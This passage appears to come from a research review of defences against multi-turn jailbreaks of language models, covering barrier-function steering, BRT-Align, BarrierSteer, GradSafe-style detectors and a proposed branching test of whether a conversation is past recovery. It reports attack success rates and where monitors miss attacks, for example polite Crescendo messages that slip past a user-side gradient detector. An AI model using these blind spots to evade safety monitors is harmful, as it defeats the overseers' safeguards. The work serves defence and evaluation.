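The barrier function nearly stopped two attacks and hardly affected three others. Exposure to an attack in training doesn't explain the difference, since the training data included Crescendo, which still succeeded 60% of the time, but not ICON, which almost never did. Hu and colleagues had reported better generalisation. When they left ActorAttack and Opposite-day out of the training data, the filter still cut success rates on Llama-3-8B from 42.5% to 17.5% for ActorAttack and from 40.5% to 15.0% for Opposite-day.

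The comparison is somewhat unfair to the barrier function. Miah and colleagues ran it with the margin at zero, a setting at which it had also done poorly against Crescendo in the original tests. TRACE had been trained on five of the seven attacks, and the barrier function on only two. But TRACE still did much better against FITD and AMA, which were new to both defences.

TRACE also declines more often as an attack continues. In adversarial conversations, it answered 97% of first messages normally, but by turn seven it declined 76%. It detected at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, but almost never in harmless conversations. This makes it better at identifying what the user is doing. It doesn't estimate whether the conversation could still recover, and its training labels contain nothing that would teach it to.

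### BRT-Align and the missing defender

BRT-Align, the method by Karnik and Bansal, works inside a single answer and reads the model's activations after each token. Its definition of the backward reachable tube is the strong one:

$$\mathcal B=\{z_0:\ \text{for every intervention } u \text{ there is a } \tau\le T \text{ with } z_\tau\in\mathcal F\}$$

The value that Karnik and Bansal train leaves the interventions out. Let $\ell(z)$ be the margin of safety in state $z$, and let $F(z)$ be the state that follows if the model picks its most probable token. Leaving out the time limit, the value with no defender satisfies

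$$V_{\text{alone}}(z)=\min\{\ell(z),\ V_{\text{alone}}(F(z))\}$$

while a value that matched the definition would satisfy

$$V_{\text{steered}}(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{u}V_{\text{steered}}(F(z+u))\Big\}$$

The defender can always choose $u=0$, which leaves the model alone, so $V_{\text{steered}}$ is never lower than $V_{\text{alone}}$. If $V_{\text{alone}}$ is positive, $V_{\text{steered}}$ is therefore positive too, but if $V_{\text{alone}}$ is negative, the state may be lost or may need only a little steering.

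Ignoring future help is reasonable for an alarm, because an operator wants to know whether the model is heading for harm, and the estimate will err on the side of intervening. But it will generally place the point of no return too early. ReGuard, the guardrail for agents by Pandya and colleagues, is closer to the second equation because its value assumes that a trained fallback policy will take over.

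Karnik and Bansal trained the value in two ways. One works backwards from the end of each answer with a recursion like the first equation, and the other labels every token with the safety of the finished answer. On Llama2-7b, the recursive version flagged 98% of the completions that turned out unsafe and passed 75% of the safe ones. The simpler version flagged 96% and passed 84%.

Since most answers are safe, a 25% false alarm rate produces many false alarms. On one of the test sets, 14.1% of Llama2-7b's answers were unsafe. If the recursive monitor had the same accuracy there, it would flag about 139 unsafe answers and 215 safe ones in every thousand. About 61% of the answers it flagged as inevitably harmful would have been safe without intervention.

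The paper reports that this monitor warns 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average. The accompanying table instead gives the position of the first flagged token, which averages between 7 and 12 for the five models. An alarm at the eighth token is early in most answers, but the amount of warning depends on where the offensive word appears.

The steering results are the best evidence of what happens when a defender intervenes. Karnik and Bansal took prompts that the models answered unsafely without steering, then let BRT-Align adjust the activations whenever the value fell too low. With the recursive value, steering made 54% to 85% of these answers safe, depending on the model. This confirms that "inevitable" here means only that harm will happen if nothing intervenes.

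The remaining 15% to 46% may also have been recoverable. On Falcon-7B, steering saved 54% of the cases with the recursive value but only 29% with the simpler one, even though the model and the kind of intervention were the same. A still better value might therefore save more.

Steering made some answers safe but poor. When Llama2-7b was heading toward a violent continuation, steering led it to invite the reader to imagine being a snowstorm instead. That answer is safe, but it counts as a recovery only if answer quality is ignored. The Ministral model's steered answers were also noticeably less related to their prompts.

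The failure set is also narrow, containing only what a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets labels offensive. A forged doctor's note or instructions for making a weapon would pass if politely worded. The same classifier supplied the training signal and scored the steered answers, so part of the improvement may come from avoiding words it flags. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge the narrow definition and say that the method would work with other classifiers. They have not yet tested it against attackers who adapt.

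### From flat walls to curved ones

BarrierSteer also steers a model's activations. It builds on SaP, the safe-polytope method that Chen, As and Krause published in 2025. A polytope is a region with flat faces, like a cut gemstone but usually in thousands of dimensions. SaP learns a set of linear constraints that safe activations $h$ should satisfy:

$$a_i^\top h\le b_i\quad\text{for every face } i$$

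When the activations fall outside, SaP searches for the nearest point inside and moves them there. The search uses gradient descent at every token that needs steering, which is slow.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, replace the flat faces with curved ones. A small network learns a barrier $b(h)$ that is positive for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones. (The sign is the opposite of the one Hu and colleagues use.) Let $v=h_t-h_{t-1}$ be the change in the activations that the model would make by itself. BarrierSteer looks for the change $u$ closest to $v$ that satisfies

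$$\nabla b(h_t)^\top u+\alpha\, b(h_t)\ge 0$$

The gradient $\nabla b$ points towards safer activations. Inside the safe region, the condition lets the state approach the boundary, but more slowly the closer it gets. Outside, the state has to move back, and a larger $\alpha$ makes it move back faster. BarrierSteer steps in only when the barrier is negative. With a single barrier, the answer is a formula that needs no search:

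$$u=v+\frac{\max\{0,\,-(\nabla b^\top v+\alpha b)\}}{\lVert\nabla b\rVert^2}\,\nabla b$$

Tran and colleagues also trained a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of risk and merged them into one smooth function. This reduced a small Qwen model's harmful answers from 22.8% to 0.9%. Steering took 2.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 191 for SaP at its usual setting.

BarrierSteer generally did much better than SaP across four models and nine kinds of attack. The table compares them on Ministral-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The adaptive attack optimises its prompts against the defended model, and neither method was trained on it.

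| | No defence | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, nine attacks | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% |
| Ministral-8B, adaptive attack | 74.0% | 70.0% | 19.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, nine attacks | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, adaptive attack | 70.0% | 67.3% | 53.0% |

The near-zero figures come from attacks of the same nine kinds used for the training data, although the harmful requests were new. Gemma still failed more than half the time against the adaptive attack, and the result varied a lot between training runs.

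SaP performed differently in the two papers that used it as a baseline. Karnik and Bansal found that on Llama2-7b it flagged nearly every completion, safe or not. Tran and colleagues found that it hardly changed how often most models refused safe questions. Both teams trained SaP on their own data, and each was proposing a competing method.

Tran and colleagues acknowledge that BarrierSteer's guarantee is modest. It applies to one step at a time, depends on the learned barrier matching what people mean by safe, and concerns activations, not text. Their derivation assumes that the defender can set the change in the activations directly, with no limit on its size. In that idealised system, the defender can always push an unsafe state back towards safety, and the theorem guarantees that such states return. Crossing the barrier is therefore a signal to start steering, and the idealised system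 has no point of no return.

The training labels support the same conclusion. If a judge called an answer unsafe, Tran and colleagues labelled the activations at all its tokens unsafe, including the opening words. The barrier therefore learns which states tended to end in unsafe answers when nobody steered the model. BRT-Align's simpler version uses the same kind of label and has the same limitation as evidence about recovery.

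Strong pushes make the models less useful. On the small Qwen model, raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 1 increased refusals of safe questions from 29% to 77% and lowered the MMLU score from 56% to 38%. Even at 0.01, the model's score on school-level mathematics fell from 24.9% to 13.0%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method preserves usefulness. The other three models lost much less.

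### Reading gradients across a conversation

A detector doesn't have to come from control theory. GradSafe, designed for single prompts, pairs the user's text with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient, the direction in which training on that pair would change the model's weights. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients. GradSafe averages some of them into a reference $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ and scores a new text $x$ by how closely its gradient points the same way:

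$$S(x)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(x,\text{"Sure"}),\ g_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

Here $L$ is the training loss for the reply, and $\theta$ covers only the weights that best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested whether this works when the harmful intent is spread over several turns. They slid a window over the user's messages, scored each window and kept the highest score. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

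With a window of three messages on Llama 3.1 8B, the detector reached 0.98 in distinguishing 537 human-written attacks from harmless conversations generated by another model. Against 2,000 real conversations from a public collection, it reached 0.76. An alarm threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7% of the generated conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Some of the real conversations contained jailbreak templates, which Sheta and colleagues kept because real traffic contains them too, so a few of these flags may have been correct.

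Longer windows made the detector worse:

| Messages scored together | Human-written attacks | Successful Crescendo attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 |

Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal from the few that reveal the attack. Even in conversations with seven or more user messages, short windows scored 0.86 and the full history 0.74. This is a little surprising because Husieva and Alvarez found harmful conversations easier to separate when the model saw the full history. However, they derived their direction from whole conversations, while GradSafe's reference comes from single prompts. Sheta and colleagues also tried a reference built from conversations and it didn't help, but they tried it on only 20 attacks.

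The Crescendo column is more worrying for anyone hoping to detect the boundary in advance. Most of the 149 successful attacks it covers looked safer to the detector than an ordinary chat when the window held two or more messages. The attack program wasn't trying to fool the detector, but its messages were polite and neutral, and the harmful material appeared in the model's answers, which the detector never reads. The probe that reads activations at an inserted assistant header had an easier task because the harmful text was already in the context.

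Reading the candidate answer as well, as TurnGate does, would give the detector more information, but Sheta and colleagues score only the user's messages, partly because an agent's answer can trigger irreversible actions.

On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure did little better than chance, with AUCs between 0.55 and 0.59. Using the full history worked best, so dilution, which seemed to explain the Llama results, doesn't explain these. The threshold from the generated conversations on Llama didn't work on Qwen either, where it flagged between 39% and 83% of the real conversations, depending on the window.

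## What would show that a state is past recovery

A trained monitor can flag a conversation as lost even though blocking one message would still save it. To check such a flag, researchers need an exact definition of "lost" and an experiment that could prove the flag wrong.

### What the claim says

Suppose someone says that the doctor's-note conversation is past recovery after turn five. Let $s$ be the state at that point, $\mathcal I$ the set of interventions the defender may use and $T$ the number of turns still to come. The claim is that

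$$P(\text{harm within } T \text{ turns}\mid s,i)\ge q\quad\text{for every } i\in\mathcal I$$

with $q$ at 95%, for example. Each $i$ is a whole plan, such as sending a reminder and then a firmer one if the employee objects, because a defender can combine interventions. The claim also has to specify the attacker.

Saying that a state is past recovery is a stronger claim than saying that the conversation has passed its point of no return by the 95% standard. A reminder that prevents the note half the time fails that standard, but because it sometimes works, the conversation isn't past recovery.

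The words "for every" make the claim hard to prove. If $\mathcal I$ contains only one fixed reminder, enough failures can establish the claim, apart from sampling error. If it contains every insertion of 50 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{235}$ of them, and a thousand failed attempts don't show that all the others would fail.

One intervention that works reliably refutes the claim that a state is past recovery. A single safe answer does not refute it, because the claim allows for one safe answer in twenty. If a new reminder prevents the harm in 20 runs out of 20, its true success rate is at least 86% with 95% confidence, however many other reminders failed. After 59 successes in a row, the researcher can say with the same confidence that the success rate is at least 95%, which meets the 95% standard for calling the state recoverable. Someone who tries hundreds of reminders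 will find a few that succeed by luck, so the best one must be retested on a fresh set of runs.

### The branching test

The experiment that fits the claim uses the fact that conversations with a model can be restored and rerun:

1. Run the attack and save the conversation after every turn.
2. From each saved turn, start many continuations, or branches, with no intervention, and as many again under each intervention in the set. The attacker stays active and can respond to what the defender does.
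3. Count the share of branches that reach the end of the horizon without harmful output. This is the recovery rate.
4. Do the same with a matched harmless conversation, and count how often the user still gets help.

The harmless match might be an employee who really was ill and wants help with an email to a manager. Without it, an intervention that makes the model refuse everything would look perfect. These are invented results for the state after turn five:

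| Intervention | Attack: no harm | Harmless match: user gets help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 98% |
| Short reminder of the rules | 4% | 97% |
| Longer reminder that mentions forged documents | 71% | 95% |
| Instruction to refuse every request | 99% | 2% |

A researcher who saw only the first two rows would have concluded that the state was past recovery, but the third row shows that it was not. The intervention in the last row also prevents the harm, but it removes nearly all the help, so anyone who counts it as a recovery should report both numbers.

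The test needs 14,400 continuations, with 300 branches for each of these four conditions at each of six turns in two conversations. That is a lot for one attack, but it requires no new theory. The history tests on Llama-3-8B changed the context in similar ways, but they measured average compliance, not the recovery rate of individual states.

### How many failures are enough

If none of $n$ independent branches recovers, the highest recovery rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

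$$r_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible recovery rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly more cautious, two-sided version of this bound, which gives 1.2% for 300 branches. The paper applies it to the rate of harmful answers in repeated samples from one fixed prompt. In its example, no sample was harmful at a temperature of 0.7, but four were at 1.0. Temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens, so a claim about a state has to specify it. A defender who can change the temperature has one more intervention to try, since a higher setting might make the rare refusals more frequent in a nearly lost state.

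A recovery rate of 1% sounds hopeless, but a defender who can resample gets more than one try. The chance that at least one of 100 answers is safe is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

A defender who can draw 100 answers and reliably pick out a safe one is more likely than not to save a state that failed in 99 out of 100 branches. Three hundred failures in a row support a claim of 95% certain harm only if the defender can draw no more than five answers. If the defender can draw 100, the researcher would need 5,841 failures.

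Much depends on how well the defender can select safe answers. Suppose about one answer in 100 is safe, and the selector passes every safe answer but also 5% of the harmful ones. Among 100 answers, it will pass about five harmful ones and one safe one. If the software then sends one of these at random, it prevents the harm only about 17% of the time.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* defines a prompt's safety by how many answers a model has to generate before one is unsafe, and predicts a lower bound on that number. For a state that is nearly past recovery, the relevant number is instead how many answers it takes to get a safe one. If each answer had a 1% chance of being safe, half of all attempts would need 69 answers or more.

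Random sampling is a slow way to find rare answers. Nazeri and colleagues search faster by treating all possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. They steer the search towards harmful branches, then add up the probabilities that the unsteered model gives to the harmful answers they find. The sum can't exceed the true probability of harm, even if the search misses many harmful answers. In principle, searching for refusals in the same way could prove a minimum recovery rate for a state thought to be past recovery.

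The search would work less well for safe answers, though. Once an answer contains something harmful, every continuation also counts as harmful, so finding one harmful opening adds the probability of all its continuations. But a refusal can still turn into compliance, so the search would have to follow each safe answer to its end, and most complete answers are individually very improbable. The search would have the best chance with short, standard refusals.

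### Ways to get the wrong answer

A judge's error rate can exceed a recovery rate of 1%. If a judge passes 2% of harmful answers as safe, a state with no recoveries will appear to have about six in 300 branches. Someone can read those six answers by hand. The opposite mistake is harder to catch, because a real recovery marked as harmful is hidden among hundreds of failures.

Human judges don't fully solve this either. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models that read both images and text, compared an automatic judge with human annotators on 200 conversations. The judge agreed with the humans' pass-or-fail decisions 89% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 91% of the time.

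The starting state can also be unrealistic, as in many prefill experiments. Even if a model cannot recover from such a state, operators might learn little from it about their own traffic, so researchers should report how often live attacks reach it.

Most tests also use an average attacker, although the claim is about the worst one. This makes states look easier to save than they are, especially if the attacker only replays recorded messages and can't respond to the intervention. Leaving interventions untried makes states look harder to save than they are. A state that is lost against a weak attacker is also lost against a stronger one, but a better intervention could still save it.

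Sampling continuations alone can make a recoverable state look lost. After a 500-token prefill, Gemma-2-9B would have refused in about one of 300 continuations, so these states would have looked past recovery until someone tried inserting an assistant header.

### Dead ends in hospital records

Doctors can't return a patient to an earlier state and try another treatment, so medical researchers have tried to use records alone to identify states past recovery. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a dead end as a state from which a bad outcome is certain whatever anyone does later. A patient in a dead end may still be alive and receiving treatment.

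Their method uses reinforcement learning with an unusual reward. The learner receives −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so a distant death counts as much as an immediate one. Let $Q_D^*(s,a)$ be the value of giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best treatments afterwards. Then $-Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the lowest achievable probability of death after that treatment, and

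$$s \text{ is a dead end}\iff Q_D^*(s,a)=-1\ \text{ for every treatment } a$$

This is the claim about conversations with $q$ set to 100%. A second value, $Q_R^*$, is computed with a reward of +1 for recovery and serves as a check. To avoid dangerous treatments, the theory also limits the probability of choosing a treatment to at most $1+Q_D^*(s,a)$. If a treatment leaves at best a 20% chance of survival, a doctor should choose it at most 20% of the time.

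Fatemi and colleagues first tried the method in a small grid world, where the learner could explore freely. The learned value was −1 almost exactly in the region from which the learner could no longer escape. They then trained neural networks on the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. The records described treatment in four-hour steps, using 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs.

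The test used on the hospital data was much looser than the definition. To limit the effect of estimation errors, the team took the median value over the 25 treatments and raised a red flag when it reached −0.25 for death or 0.75 for recovery. A flagged patient could therefore have an estimated 25% risk of death under the median treatment, and a lower risk under a better one.

The team reports that, according to these flags, 2.7% of the patients who died had entered a dead end up to 48 hours earlier, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. Twenty-four hours before death, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. Red flags lasted more than eight hours in 32.6% of the patients who died and 0.5% of the survivors.

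Although the false positive rates are very low, a large share of the flagged patients may have survived, because the held-out test group had 2,660 survivors and only 282 patients who died. If the 48-hour rates apply to the whole group, the method flagged about eight patients who died and five who lived, and those five can't have been in dead ends. Some of the eight might also have lived with a different treatment. We can't tell from the records, because each patient received only one course of treatment. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading red flags as exact dead ends, and they found better treatments than the ones given seemed to be available.

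A follow-up, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), applied the method to 6,188 sepsis patients from a newer database, using a version that also estimates risk. Both papers try to determine whether anything could still help a patient, so they aim to measure loss of recoverability, although they can only estimate it.

Fatemi and colleagues suggest that their method could also be used on automated dialogue. Chatbot logs would have the same weakness as hospital records if the operator always reacted the same way, because they would contain no data on other interventions. But a researcher could use the method to pick out suspicious states from a large log, then restore those conversations and run the branching test on them.

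### Survival curves

Medical statisticians also study how long patients survive, and several teams have applied their tools to conversations. A survival curve $S(t)$ gives the share of conversations that haven't yet failed after turn $t$. The standard estimate, named after Kaplan and Meier, is

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{j\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

where $n_j$ is the number of conversations still running without a failure when turn $j$ begins, and $d_j$ is the number that fail at that turn. Suppose 100 conversations begin, 10 fail at turn one and 18 of the remaining 90 at turn two. Twenty then end safely, and 13 of the remaining 52 fail at turn three. The estimate after turn three is $0.9\times0.8\times0.75=54\%$. Simply counting the 59 that never failed would give a higher figure, because the 20 short conversations had no chance to fail at turn three.

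In *SaFeR-Steer*, a conversation fails at the first answer that scores below 2 on a safety scale from −3 to 3. Training increased the share of conversations that survived ten turns from 4% to 71%. The trained model's survival rate varied with the cutoff, from 80% at a cutoff of 0 to 42% at a cutoff of 3.

Each of these survival curves describes the time to failure under one controller, usually the model left to itself. In the notation of Massiani and colleagues, a state $x$ under a controller $u$ has a time to failure $t_f(x,u)$, which is infinite if the system never fails. A state is past recovery in their sense only if $t_f(x,u)$ is finite for every $u$.

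In *SaFeR-Steer*, the smaller of the two main models gave at least one unsafe answer in 82% of conversations before training, but its last answer was unsafe in only 56%. If both figures use the same cutoff, about a third of the conversations that failed at some point ended with a safe answer. After training, 32% of conversations included an unsafe answer and under 3% ended with one. The first failure didn't prevent the model from returning to safe answers, even though the harm was already done.

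Researchers also look at the hazard, which is the chance of failing at a given turn after not failing at any earlier one. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) estimates the hazard of a model abandoning a correct answer during up to eight rounds of pressure. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to keep waiting before they ate. GPT-4o-mini's hazard stayed low and nearly flat, Qwen3-235B's was concentrated in the first few minutes, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose both early and late. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) measures time in attack strategies tried instead of turns, which shows how much effort an attacker needs.

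A mixture of conversations with different failure rates can produce a peak in the hazard even if none of them reaches a point of no return. Suppose half of all conversations have a constant 50% chance of failing at each turn, and the other half a constant 5%. The overall hazard starts at 27.5% and falls to about 8% by turn five because the fragile conversations fail first, even though the risk within each conversation stays the same. Branching from saved states avoids this mixing because every branch starts from the same conversation.

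### Statistical certificates

A certificate guarantees a bound on a measured risk. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain that certificates for language models are statistical because there are far too many possible prompts to check, and some will always produce failures. A tester therefore draws prompts at random and bounds the probability of a bad answer. The draws must be independent and come from the same distribution. Branches from one saved state can meet this condition, unless the attacker uses what it learned in one branch in the next.

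Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, estimated the risk of a catastrophic answer over a whole conversation. For each harmful goal, they built a network of related questions, drew 50 series of questions from it and checked whether any answer was catastrophic. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the median 95% interval for this risk was 72% to 94% under one way of drawing questions. A model with no catastrophic answers in 50 conversations could still have a true risk of up to 7.1%. These figures are averages over the chosen questions, so a skilled attacker could succeed much more often.

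In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) seek safety guarantees that hold against the worst-case attacker. Multiplying the guarantees for each turn gives a weak bound, since 95% per turn becomes 60% over ten turns. They get better bounds by grouping similar conversation states and assuming that the margin of safety rarely shrinks sharply in one turn.

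The formal guarantee covers only attackers who change a few characters of a given message, so it doesn't apply to someone who rewords a request. For Llama-2-7B, the certified minimum chance of staying safe was 36% over five turns and 2% over twenty. Under a gradually escalating attack, the model stayed safe in 55% of trials over five turns and 22% over twenty. Because the 2% is a minimum, it isn't evidence that the other 98% of conversations would fail.

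Both kinds of certificate bound the chance of a failure within a given number of turns, so they measure time to failure. The attacker can vary, but nobody intervenes beyond the defences already running. Wang and colleagues' sampling method could measure loss of recoverability if every sampled conversation started from the same saved state and a defender intervened in each one.
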